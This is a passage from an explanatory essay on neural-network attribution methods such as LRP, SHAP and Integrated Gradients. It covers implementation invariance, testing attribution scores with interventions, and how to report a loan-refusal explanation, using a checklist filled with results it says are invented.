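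A developer with the weights can investigate how the network reaches its answer, but an LRP heatmap alone isn't evidence about that. The developer has to show that a score reflects the computation and not an arbitrary rule. In the x₁·x₂·x₃ example from You and colleagues, regrouping the multiplication doubles x₃'s AttnLRP score from 6 to 12. The two networks do group the multiplication differently, but changing any input has the same effect in both. The higher score therefore comes from the halving rule and doesn't mean that x₃ contributes more to the output.

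A developer can test an explanation by splitting or merging the network's layers without changing its outputs, then recomputing the scores. If the scores change, the developer needs an intervention that shows a corresponding difference in the computation. For component scores, that means changing the component and checking whether the output responds as the score predicts.

Even interventions may be consistent with several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different subnetworks each computed XOR perfectly, and any given one had several valid interpretations. A developer who finds a circuit that reproduces a behaviour can therefore claim to have found a sufficient mechanism, but would need to rule out the alternatives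 to call it the mechanism.

Both black-box and white-box explanations can also be manipulated by altering a model or an input so that the scores change substantially while the predictions barely change.

### Should the wiring matter?

Sundararajan and colleagues defend implementation invariance partly by defining attribution as assigning credit for an output to the inputs, a definition that does not mention how the network is built. The disconnected image regions give a practical argument for it too, because adding a layer that had no effect on the output redirected most of the relevance.

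A stronger argument would be that two models with the same outputs also reason in the same way. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies this as an assumption behind some work on language models. If it is true, any method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful to at least one of them.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two systems for adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. They always give the same answers with the same confidence, but one stores a separate answer for every pair of numbers, while the other applies one shared rule. On a 12-hour clock, the first system has 144 entries, and an engineer could change the answer to 7 + 8 without affecting the other 143. Changing the shared rule would affect many answers. The systems seem to reason differently despite their identical outputs,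 and the difference matters to anyone who has to correct one of them.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* warns that without invariance, attributions may carry information about a network's architecture. A developer studying the architecture would want that information. But as with networks A and B, different scores for the two clocks wouldn't show which one uses a table.

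Claims about dependence, amounts and decisions concern the function a model computes, so they should rest on invariant scores, which are the same for any two models that compute the same function. A claim about reasoning needs a method that can distinguish between mechanisms, so invariant input scores can't support it. Scores that depend on the model's wiring might help to find a mechanism, but only an intervention can confirm it.

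A partial compromise is to rewrite a network in a standard form before applying LRP, for example by merging consecutive linear layers, as *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) recommends. Merging the layers in a + b − b leaves b with a weight of zero, so it no longer gets any relevance. This removes only the differences that come from redundant layers. It doesn't help with x₁·x₂·x₃, where neither grouping is more standard than the other.

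The implementation invariance axiom applies only to networks that give the same output for every input. *Signal or noise?* applies it more loosely, to classifiers of heart recordings trained on the same data with different random seeds. The correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52, which the study treats as a conflict with the axiom because the networks all performed well. But networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions, and then even an invariant method should give them different scores. The low correlation is still a good reason not to treat one network's heatmap as a finding about hearts.

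### What to report

Return to the refused applicant, and suppose the bank's report reads:

> SHAP shows that low savings caused the refusal. The model reasoned that the applicant could not absorb a financial shock. With more savings she would have been approved, because people with low savings are more likely to default.

The report doesn't specify an output or a baseline. No intervention supports its claim about reasoning, and no query supports its claim about approval. Its claim about defaults is about borrowers, whom the SHAP analysis didn't cover.

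Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. Filled in for this case, with invented results, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Neural network trained on past loans; log-odds of approval for one applicant |
| Features and display | The 12 fields on the form; signed scores, not rescaled |
| Baseline | 200 approved applicants, drawn at random |
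| Absent features | Values copied from the approved applicants, ignoring correlations with the fields kept (marginal) |
| Coalitions | All 4,096 |
| Properties | Scores sum to the gap from the baseline and are the same for any network with the same outputs |
| Error | None from sampling coalitions; across 20 redrawn baselines, savings scored −1.0 to −0.8 and always ranked first |
| Sanity check | Scores changed when the network's weights were randomised |
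| Faithfulness | Replacing savings and debt with baseline values raised the log-odds from −0.4 to 0.9; replacing random pairs raised it to −0.1 on average |
| Known weaknesses | Savings and income have a correlation of 0.6, so some coalitions describe unlikely applicants |

The sanity check adds little here, because Shapley values pass it almost automatically. A more serious gap is that the checklist doesn't ask for the conclusion the reader should draw, or for a direct test of it. With both added, the report could read:

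> The network gave this applicant a 40% probability of approval (log-odds −0.4), below the bank's threshold of 50%. The average log-odds for approved applicants was 1.6. Marginal Shapley values divide the gap of −2.0 into −0.9 for her savings of $2,000, −0.6 for her existing debt and −0.5 for the other ten fields combined. When we changed only her savings, the probability rose to 47% at $5,000 and 52% at $8,000, which is enough for approval. We did not study how the network computes its answer, or whether saving more makes a borrower more likely to repay.
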